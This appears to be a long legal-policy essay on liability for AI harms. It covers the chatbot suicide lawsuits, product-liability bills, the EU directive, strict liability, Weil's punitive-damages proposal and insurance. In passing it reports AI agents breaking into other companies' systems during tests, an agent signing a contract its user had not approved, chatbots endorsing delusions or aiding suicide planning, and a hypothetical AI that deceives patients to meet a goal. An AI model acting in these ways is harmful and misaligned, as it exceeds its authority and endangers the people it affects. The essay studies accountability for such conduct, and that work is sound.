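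The consumer-expectation test is simpler for a claimant. People don't expect a safeguard to wear off as they keep talking to a chatbot, just as drivers don't expect their brakes to fade on a long trip. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on this test. OpenAI could cite a 1994 case in which California's supreme court limited the test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. The Raines seem to have the stronger argument, because a juror doesn't need to know how a language model works to have a view on whether it should help a child plan his suicide.

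OpenAI could have warned users about long conversations at almost no cost, but an on-screen warning would probably not have protected a suicidal 16-year-old. Courts also generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that was readily available.

### *Garcia* and the line between an app and its ideas

American law traditionally defines a product as a tangible object that someone sells. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* by two people who had relied on the book, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It said that aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what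 its makers designed it to do.

A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart in some ways, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major case to raise the question of which it resembles more. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become obsessed with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its app, Character.AI, was a service and that the alleged harm came from ideas and expression.

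In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component.

This distinction works well for age checks but is harder to apply to the behaviour at the centre of these suits. The quality of a book's printing does not affect what the author says about mushrooms, but a chatbot's words come from the same training as its safeguards. If a developer trains a model to be so agreeable that it endorses a user's delusions, the complaint is about both the design and the words.

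If the January 2026 settlement stands, no appeals court will use *Garcia* to clarify the point. The settlement covers the company, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the deal as "in principle". The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Conway's ruling remains useful to other claimants, but it is one trial judge's decision at an early stage and binds no other court.

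### *Raine* and the cases joined to it

On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), combined *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of the group. Despite the group's title, the court did not decide that ChatGPT is a product. No ruling on that question in *Raine* appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

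The plaintiffs who asked the Superior Court of California to combine the cases framed their claims around features of ChatGPT: its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree with users, its efforts to prolong conversations, and its availability at any hour. This framing closely follows the part of *Garcia* that favoured claimants.

OpenAI argues that the boy, Adam Raine, misused ChatGPT. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says he broke its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also cites a term under which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

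Misuse is a weak defence if the maker could have foreseen it, though in California a user's own fault can still reduce the damages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adam Raine died six months before OpenAI released that figure, so it does not prove what the company knew when he died. OpenAI's terms of service may be better evidence, because the company would have had little reason to prohibit questions about suicide unless it expected users to ask them.

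A federal court may decide whether ChatGPT is a product before the California court does, and the two could disagree. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court, while his mother's estate has a suit in the California group. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

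The number of suits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits two days later. Some claimants never used the chatbot. *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times) describes a suit by the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" about the gunman or was not properly designed to recognise the threat. Product liability can protect bystanders as well as users, but she will have to answer the argument that the gunman caused the deaths.

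### Free speech and Section 230

Even if a chatbot is a product, developers have two defences under federal law. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech covered its chatbots' output. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, which is the better argument because it doesn't require a speaker with something to express. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

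Developers who argue that chatbot output is speech face a difficulty, because nobody at the company chose the words or meant anything by them. Courts also impose liability for words in many settings, including fraud, defamation and bad medical advice. A finding that chatbot output is speech would make product liability suits harder to win, especially those about a chatbot's opinions, but it wouldn't end all of them.

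Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines' complaint. A company loses this protection for material it helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own replies. Two of the law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. A developer can respond that the user's prompts and other people's writing in the training data shape each reply, but that argument seems weak when the model produced the sentence in dispute.

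Claims about design can also avoid Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash to sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Section 230 did not bar the suit because the parents were suing Snap for designing the filter, not for publishing anyone's message.

### Two bills that would settle the question

A legislature could settle by statute whether a model is a product. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal claim. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The institute published it in July 2026 with a summary of its reasons, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026).

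| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Almost any software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by algorithm | General-purpose models that could cause death, serious harm or major disruption without meaningful human control |
| Who can sue | Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general, the US Attorney General | Anyone with a claim under the state's product liability law |
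| Purely financial loss | Covered | Left to state law |
| Main exception for developers | Someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause | Someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, and the developer can prove it |
| Compliance with safety rules | Relevant but not decisive | Not a defence by itself |
| Existing state law | Overrides it only where the two conflict; states may go further | Adds to existing claims |
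| Date of the harm | Any date, if the suit follows enactment | On or after the date the law takes effect |

Both bills address arguments that companies have made in the chatbot suits. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be liable for harm from a dangerous defect even if the user misused the system, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The Future of Life Institute's bill would bar the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Both bills would also stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability, though the AI LEAD Act would allow reasonable limits.

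The AI LEAD Act has some drafting problems. One of its claims amounts to negligence with an extra requirement. The claimant must prove that the developer designed the system without reasonable care and, in most cases, that a reasonable alternative design existed. Another claim makes the developer strictly liable, however careful it was, if the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The bill does not define that phrase, so a court would have to decide whether this claim also requires an alternative design. If it doesn't, few claimants will choose the first. A claimant also does not have to prove an alternative design when the original was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this term either.

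The institute's bill keeps each state's existing defect tests and adds factors for courts to consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer secured it, and whether the developer tested it properly before release. Most of these concern the company's conduct, so claimants would again have to argue about whether the developer was careful. Still, the factors would give developers a reason to look for danger, because a company that skipped its tests would find it harder to defend its model. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks, and these provisions are a more practical response than extra damages after a successful suit. They would work less well for risks that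 nobody has thought to test for.

The institute describes its bill as narrower than it is. Its summary says the bill covers only models trained with 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that few companies reach, and that liability falls only on frontier developers. But the bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities and sets no minimum amount of computing. Anyone who develops or controls such a model counts as a frontier developer. One qualifying capability is causing severe psychological harm, and the chatbot suits allege that models already in wide use have caused such harm. The bill also makes distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if they contributed to the harm.

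The institute's bill could face a bigger free speech problem than the Senate's because it treats harmful outputs as the product of the model for liability purposes, which is the step Conway avoided in *Garcia*. The Senate bill includes a finding that its rules do not implicate expressive speech, but courts would decide that for themselves. Neither bill mentions Section 230. A state could not override that law, but Congress could settle in one sentence whether it applies.

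Neither bill would clearly help Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act covers financial loss, which would remove the main obstacle to Hugging Face's negligence claim, and it applies to harms that predate it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says applying the law retroactively could be unfair to defendants. But the Act gives individuals and attorneys general the right to sue, and Hugging Face is a corporation, though one of the Act's headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The main product claims also depend on the state of the system "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI never sold the research model that took part in the attack, and it had reduced the safeguards for the test. State product liability law also generally requires a sale or something close to it, and the institute's bill does not clearly remove that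 requirement.

The AI LEAD Act is unlikely to pass in its present form. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it as introduced at the end of August, and it will expire with the current Congress. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it. State bills face a different obstacle, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. According to Leake & Andersson, the order does not address product liability, so it is unclear whether the task force would challenge a law like the institute's.

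### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 defines "product" to include software, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

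Models released before that date remain under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. But a substantial modification counts as a new release, so a major update could bring an older model under the new directive.

Parents in Germany who brought a claim like the Raines' over a chatbot released in 2027 would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether the chatbot met that standard, the court would consider the needs of its likely users and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

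Claimants would start with little evidence, but if they presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court could also order the developer to present that evidence in an easily understood form. This is narrower than discovery in an American lawsuit, but a substantial change in countries where a party usually has to find its own evidence.

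The court would presume that the chatbot was defective if the developer failed to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use had caused the damage. If the parents established a defect and the harm was typical of that defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the harm.

Another presumption may matter more for AI. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant has to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The parents would not have to explain how the model works. This lower standard would help claimants in German courts, which ordinarily require the judge to be convinced, whereas US claimants already have to show only that each element is more likely than not.

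The developer could rebut any of these presumptions. It could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It might use this defence for behaviour that no known test could have revealed. But the relevant period includes the time the product remained under the developer's control, and a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it long after release. It would struggle to use the defence for a problem that became known while people were still using the model. Member states can also remove the defence in some circumstances.

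In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble keeps this principle by stating that information is not a product. Developers may cite this principle when a chatbot gives harmful advice, but they would then have to explain how to separate the advice from the AI system, which is a product.

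The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own, so the man whose agent signed a 24,000-franc sponsorship deal while he slept could not recover his loss under the directive.

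A European company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under the directive for three reasons. Only human beings can claim, the directive does not cover professional property such as the company's servers, and a developer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market. The company would have to sue under a member state's general law of fault instead.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

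The European Commission had proposed a second law for claims of that kind, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have kept each country's fault rules but made them easier to use against AI companies. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful behaviour. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules, for any kind of loss that national law recognised.

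The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Some governments and members of the European Parliament had doubted that Europe needed another liability law alongside the new product rules and the EU's AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the directive would not have produced uniform rules because each country would have implemented it differently. Axel Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on it, blamed industry lobbying for the withdrawal.

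Both explanations may be partly true. The proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and the Commission abandoned it while promising businesses lighter regulation. Virkkunen's objection is accurate, but it equally supports using a regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state.

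## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance for catastrophes

A developer could take every reasonable precaution, release a model that no court would call defective, and still cause a disaster. The victims might then recover nothing under negligence or product liability law. An older rule, strict liability for activities that remain very dangerous however carefully people carry them out, could still make the developer pay. Lawyers disagree about whether that rule covers frontier AI. Even if it does, the worst disasters would cost more than any developer could pay.

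### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the houses it damages, even if it was as careful as possible. Lawyers call blasting an abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activity. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives handling nuclear waste as another example and argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category.

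The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir had burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent engineers and was not careless himself. The Lords still held him liable, because he had stored something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

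One argument for the rule is that courts in negligence cases ask how carefully someone acted, but rarely whether they should have acted at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A driver who had to pay for every accident would have a reason to consider that risk before setting out. Weil wants developers to do the same before releasing a model they do not fully understand, and sometimes to delay the release.

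Strict liability of this kind covers only the sort of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 Washington's supreme court rejected a strict liability claim by a mink farmer whose animals had killed their young after nearby blasting frightened them. Blasting is considered dangerous because it can throw rock, not because it can frighten animals. By the same logic, a developer that was strictly liable because its model could hack power stations would not be strictly liable when the model gave someone bad medical advice.

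### Whether frontier AI qualifies

American courts usually take their tests from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the case law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars called the American Law Institute. The second Restatement lists six factors for a court to weigh together:

- whether there is a high risk of some harm
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk
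- whether the activity is uncommon
- whether the place is unsuitable for it
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Under the third Restatement, which some states now follow, a claimant must show that the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it is not in common usage.

Claimants have some good evidence on the first requirement, and much of it comes from developers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic concedes in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO) that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But a judge would want evidence about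 the particular model that did the damage, and a statement about future systems provides little.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them. The third Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common usage even where a single company does it, because the wires run everywhere. A judge could take the same view of chatbots. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many more developers, which would make them less unusual. He also notes that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to sellers.

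The Hugging Face intrusion fits the doctrine better than the sale of a chatbot because OpenAI was using the agents itself, and few companies test hacking agents with reduced safeguards. But in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose toxic cargo had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak and that negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI could make the same argument about its test network, though that would come close to admitting negligence. The third Restatement also limits the rule to physical harm, so the two companies would again argue over whether a server that needs rebuilding is damaged property.

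Weil himself accepts that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would substantially change the law. Trial judges seem unlikely to make that change on their own, but a legislature can make it with one sentence in a statute.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for state legislatures, separate from the institute's product liability bill. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, so a claimant would not have to meet either Restatement's test for such activities. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model caused. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless or that the model was defective.

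Under the bill, a company is a frontier developer if it has conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The number is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can do at least two kinds of mental task and is capable of catastrophic harm. The institute's product liability bill has no computing threshold.

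**Catastrophic harm.** The bill counts any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose loss would be debilitating for the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Under the bill, deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from the cumulative operation of one developer's models over 12 months. Including cumulative harm makes the bill broader than its title suggests. If a popular chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in a year, the developer could be strictly liable for all of them. The family of the 40th victim would not know whether the rule covered them until the total reached 100.

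The bill makes every frontier developer that contributed to the model jointly and severally liable, and those that pay can recover a share from the others. It exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, universities and users, though they remain subject to other laws. It also exempts a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, unless that company is itself a frontier developer. If such a company removed the safeguards and disaster followed, the original developer would face strict liability and the small company only ordinary claims. That is hard to defend as fair, but the small company would probably have little money to pay victims anyway.

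A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had its own intentions. California's AB 316 already bars the first of these defences. In a strict liability claim, barring the others would matter mainly for causation, because a developer might otherwise argue that the model's own decision broke the link between the company and the harm.

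**Contracts and enforcement.** Developers could not use their terms of service to force victims into arbitration or limit their damages, and a contract that made a customer cover the developer's liability would be void. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure. Victims would have six years to sue after they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

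The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues in its summary of the bill that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. This is the strongest reason for the bill. Many suits are already under way, so the summary exaggerates when it claims that the industry faces almost none of the accountability that less dangerous activities face.

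None of the known incidents of 2026 would reach the bill's thresholds. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead shield developers that met certain conditions from some claims over disasters of this size. A bigger limitation of the institute's bill is that it does not address whether the developer could pay. It would work best for disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer is worth.

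### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it might owe. It can't lose more than its total assets, so once the possible harm exceeds them, the threat of damages stops growing with the harm. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

Suppose a developer is worth $850 billion and its next model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The developer could eliminate this risk for $2 billion.

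| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 trillion | $850 billion |
| Expected loss (1 in 1,000) | $5 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net result of taking it | Gain of $3 billion | Loss of $1.15 billion |

The precaution is clearly worth taking, but a developer interested only in money would not take it. The problem is probably worse in practice, because investors would pay $850 billion for the company only when it is doing well. After a disaster, its shares would fall and victims could collect much less.

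Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability handles this problem worse than negligence does. In a variant of the example, the developer can only halve the risk, to 1 in 2,000, at a cost of $500 million. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $2.5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages would fall from $850 million to $425 million, which saves it less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, it would save the full $850 million if the precaution convinced a jury that it had been careful. Even a one-in-five chance of convincing the jury would make the precaution worthwhile, assuming the developer would certainly lose without it.

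This is a good argument against relying on strict liability alone for the largest risks. But negligence doesn't solve the problem in the original example either, because no rule will make a company spend $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $850 million. Ramakrishnan's argument also depends on juries considering how careful a company had been, which they might be unwilling to do after a disaster that killed thousands of people.

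Companies do not act only on expected damages. Their executives have reputations and consciences, and human extinction would kill them too. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. But a liability rule is most useful against companies that would not take such steps voluntarily.

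### Weil's answer: punitive damages for near misses

Because a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes charging it for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the risk. He described this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first released in 2024. The victim of the smaller accident would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, which courts normally use to punish or deter. These damages would reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

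He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The injured patients can sue for a sum the defendants can afford, but the deception shows that the system would pursue a goal by means its makers had not intended. A more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

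The basic calculation is simple:

punitive award = (chance of catastrophe × harm beyond what the developer could pay) ÷ chance of a smaller accident

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion more than the developer could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million. If the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind, the punitive damages for that accident should be $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion. Before release, the developer then faces a 1-in-100 chance of owing $10 billion, an expected cost equal to the expected unpaid harm.

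For this to work, smaller accidents must be much more common than catastrophes. In the example they are 100 times as likely. If they were no more likely than the catastrophe, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning accidents per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times what a company could insure against. With only ten, they probably can't deal with the most extreme risks, and he would consider requiring a regulator's approval before models are released.

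The formula also works only if the victim always notices and sues. If half of all smaller accidents went undetected, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models might have gone undetected, the award would need to be $20 billion to have the same effect. A developer that expected an award that large would also have much less reason to tell a victim who hadn't noticed the accident.

Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger. If a filter halved the chance of a smaller accident but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, it would still save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages. Weil accepts this point in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on whether preventing the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That correction is right in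 principle, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

### Estimating the risk and staying within the Constitution

The award in the example depends heavily on the risk estimate of 1 in 10,000. It would be $100 billion if the court accepted an estimate of 1 in 1,000 from the claimant's expert, but $100 million if it accepted one in a million from the defendant's. Both estimates are well within the range of views that serious people hold about AI.

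In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Weil says he expects trials with rival experts and a rough estimate from the jury. The jury would have to decide how dangerous the developer should have thought the model at issue was when it trained and released it, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity. The way the model failed would be part of the evidence. Weil thinks errors would matter little if juries guessed too high about as often as too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

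There is little reason to expect jurors' errors in estimating the risk of a catastrophe to cancel out. Jurors who have just heard how a model deceived sick people may overestimate the chance of something worse, or they may refuse to believe in a catastrophe that has never happened and award almost nothing. Courts have no record of past catastrophes they could use to correct either mistake.

The legal limits are a bigger obstacle. State law generally allows punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, so a developer that had been merely careless, or careful but unlucky, would not owe them. A legislature could change that rule, but not the limits that the US Supreme Court has drawn from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In 2003 the court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. If a jury gave Hugging Face $5 million in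 compensation, it could safely add at most about $45 million in punitive damages, whereas an award of $10 billion would be 2,000 times the compensation.

Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on top of $19,000 in compensation. Several justices relied on the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have caused if it had succeeded. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people who are not part of the lawsuit. Weil's proposal seems to conflict with that decision, because nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe are outside the lawsuit.

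A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty payable to the state, because the limit on punitive damages in private suits would not apply in the same way. But the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines, and a company facing a $10 billion penalty after a small accident would argue that it was excessive.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Drivers must carry insurance partly because many of them could not pay for a serious crash, and Weil would put a similar requirement on AI developers. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, his current framework would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have to examine the model and set a premium before anything went wrong, and a developer that could not find an insurer could not go ahead.

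Insurance depends on liability to have this effect. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that a company that never expects to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Even if the law required the company to buy a policy, the premium would not reflect the danger, because the insurer would not expect to pay either.

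Compulsory insurance would add little to what victims could collect from the largest developers. Weil told Filan that policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, which is just over 1% of the value of the $850 billion company in the earlier example. Insurance could add much more if the developer were smaller, since $10 billion could be many times its assets. For the largest developers, the main benefit would be that an insurer with its own money at stake would inspect the model.

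The nuclear industry has the best-known scheme for risks that ordinary insurance can't cover. In the 1950s private companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims, and insurers would not offer enough cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor's operator now has to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide anything further. After a serious accident, operators can't avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care.

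Weil rejects this as a model for AI. A cap makes sense if the aim is to get money to victims quickly, but his main aim is to make developers fear the risk. In the earlier example, limiting liability to $16 billion would cut the developer's expected damages for a 1-in-1,000 disaster from $850 million to $16 million. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so safety rules can make up for limited liability, whereas nobody yet knows how to write such rules for advanced AI.

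The shared pool may be more worth copying than the cap. A reactor operator that must help pay for its competitors' accidents has a reason to care how they run their plants, and frontier developers might watch one another more closely under a similar arrangement. But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of frontier developers, so each developer would have to promise much more. Five companies contributing $10 billion each would raise $50 billion, or 1% of the cost of the $5 trillion disaster.

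### What insurers cover and exclude

No insurer sells cover close to this scale. Reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in saying so, since his company hopes to provide the missing cover. Some people in the industry want the federal government to cover the largest losses, as it does for nuclear power.

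Anthropic's IPO filing also warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies put many warnings in these filings to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so this one is not a forecast. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to pay in full for one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

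Insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from the general liability policies that most businesses carry. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation that arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) describes a broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley labels "absolute".

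By midyear, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until businesses renewed their policies.

These exclusions mostly affect the businesses that use AI. A hospital that loses its cover may ask the model's developer to promise to pay any claims, which would move the risk back to the developer. Sellers reports that Anthropic has already given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the loss of cover threatens the spread of AI, and wants the government to help build a proper insurance market.

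Policies written for AI have gaps too. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The first kind probably wouldn't cover an unreleased research model that broke into another company's systems during a test. The second kind might not cover any frontier model, since nobody can fully explain how they work.

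### Innovation, open models and moving abroad

The main objection to strict liability is that it could deprive the public of useful AI. Ramakrishnan develops it most fully. A developer receives only part of its model's benefit, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft would give it a reason to make its model worse at teaching programming. Similarly, a developer liable whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse to give that information to worried parents.

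Weil replies that governments should subsidise the useful activity directly and leave liability to deal with the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help the worried parents, because however much the developer received, it would still save money by refusing to answer their question. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would change its decision, and no government will calculate one for every kind. He seems to be right.

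The objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes. Developers would not need to refuse ordinary questions if they were strictly liable only for attacks on power grids and the like. The institute's bill partly loses this advantage because it adds up deaths over a year, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably contribute to 100 deaths through ordinary medical answers. Limiting that clause to single events, or to a defined set of dangerous capabilities, would avoid the problem. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can define such capabilities clearly, since the ability to find flaws in software helps people repair it as well as attack it.

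Weil argues that liability would slow innovation only when a developer expected to cause nearly as much harm as benefit, which is when it should slow down. Weil and Arnold add that if the pessimists are wrong and no disaster occurs, developers will owe nothing, whereas a safety regulation costs money either way. This is a fair reply to people who think the risk is tiny, though companies would still pay for lawyers and insurance. However, weak liability rules have sometimes helped a valuable industry. American vaccine makers were leaving the market in the 1980s until Congress moved most claims into a compensation fund.

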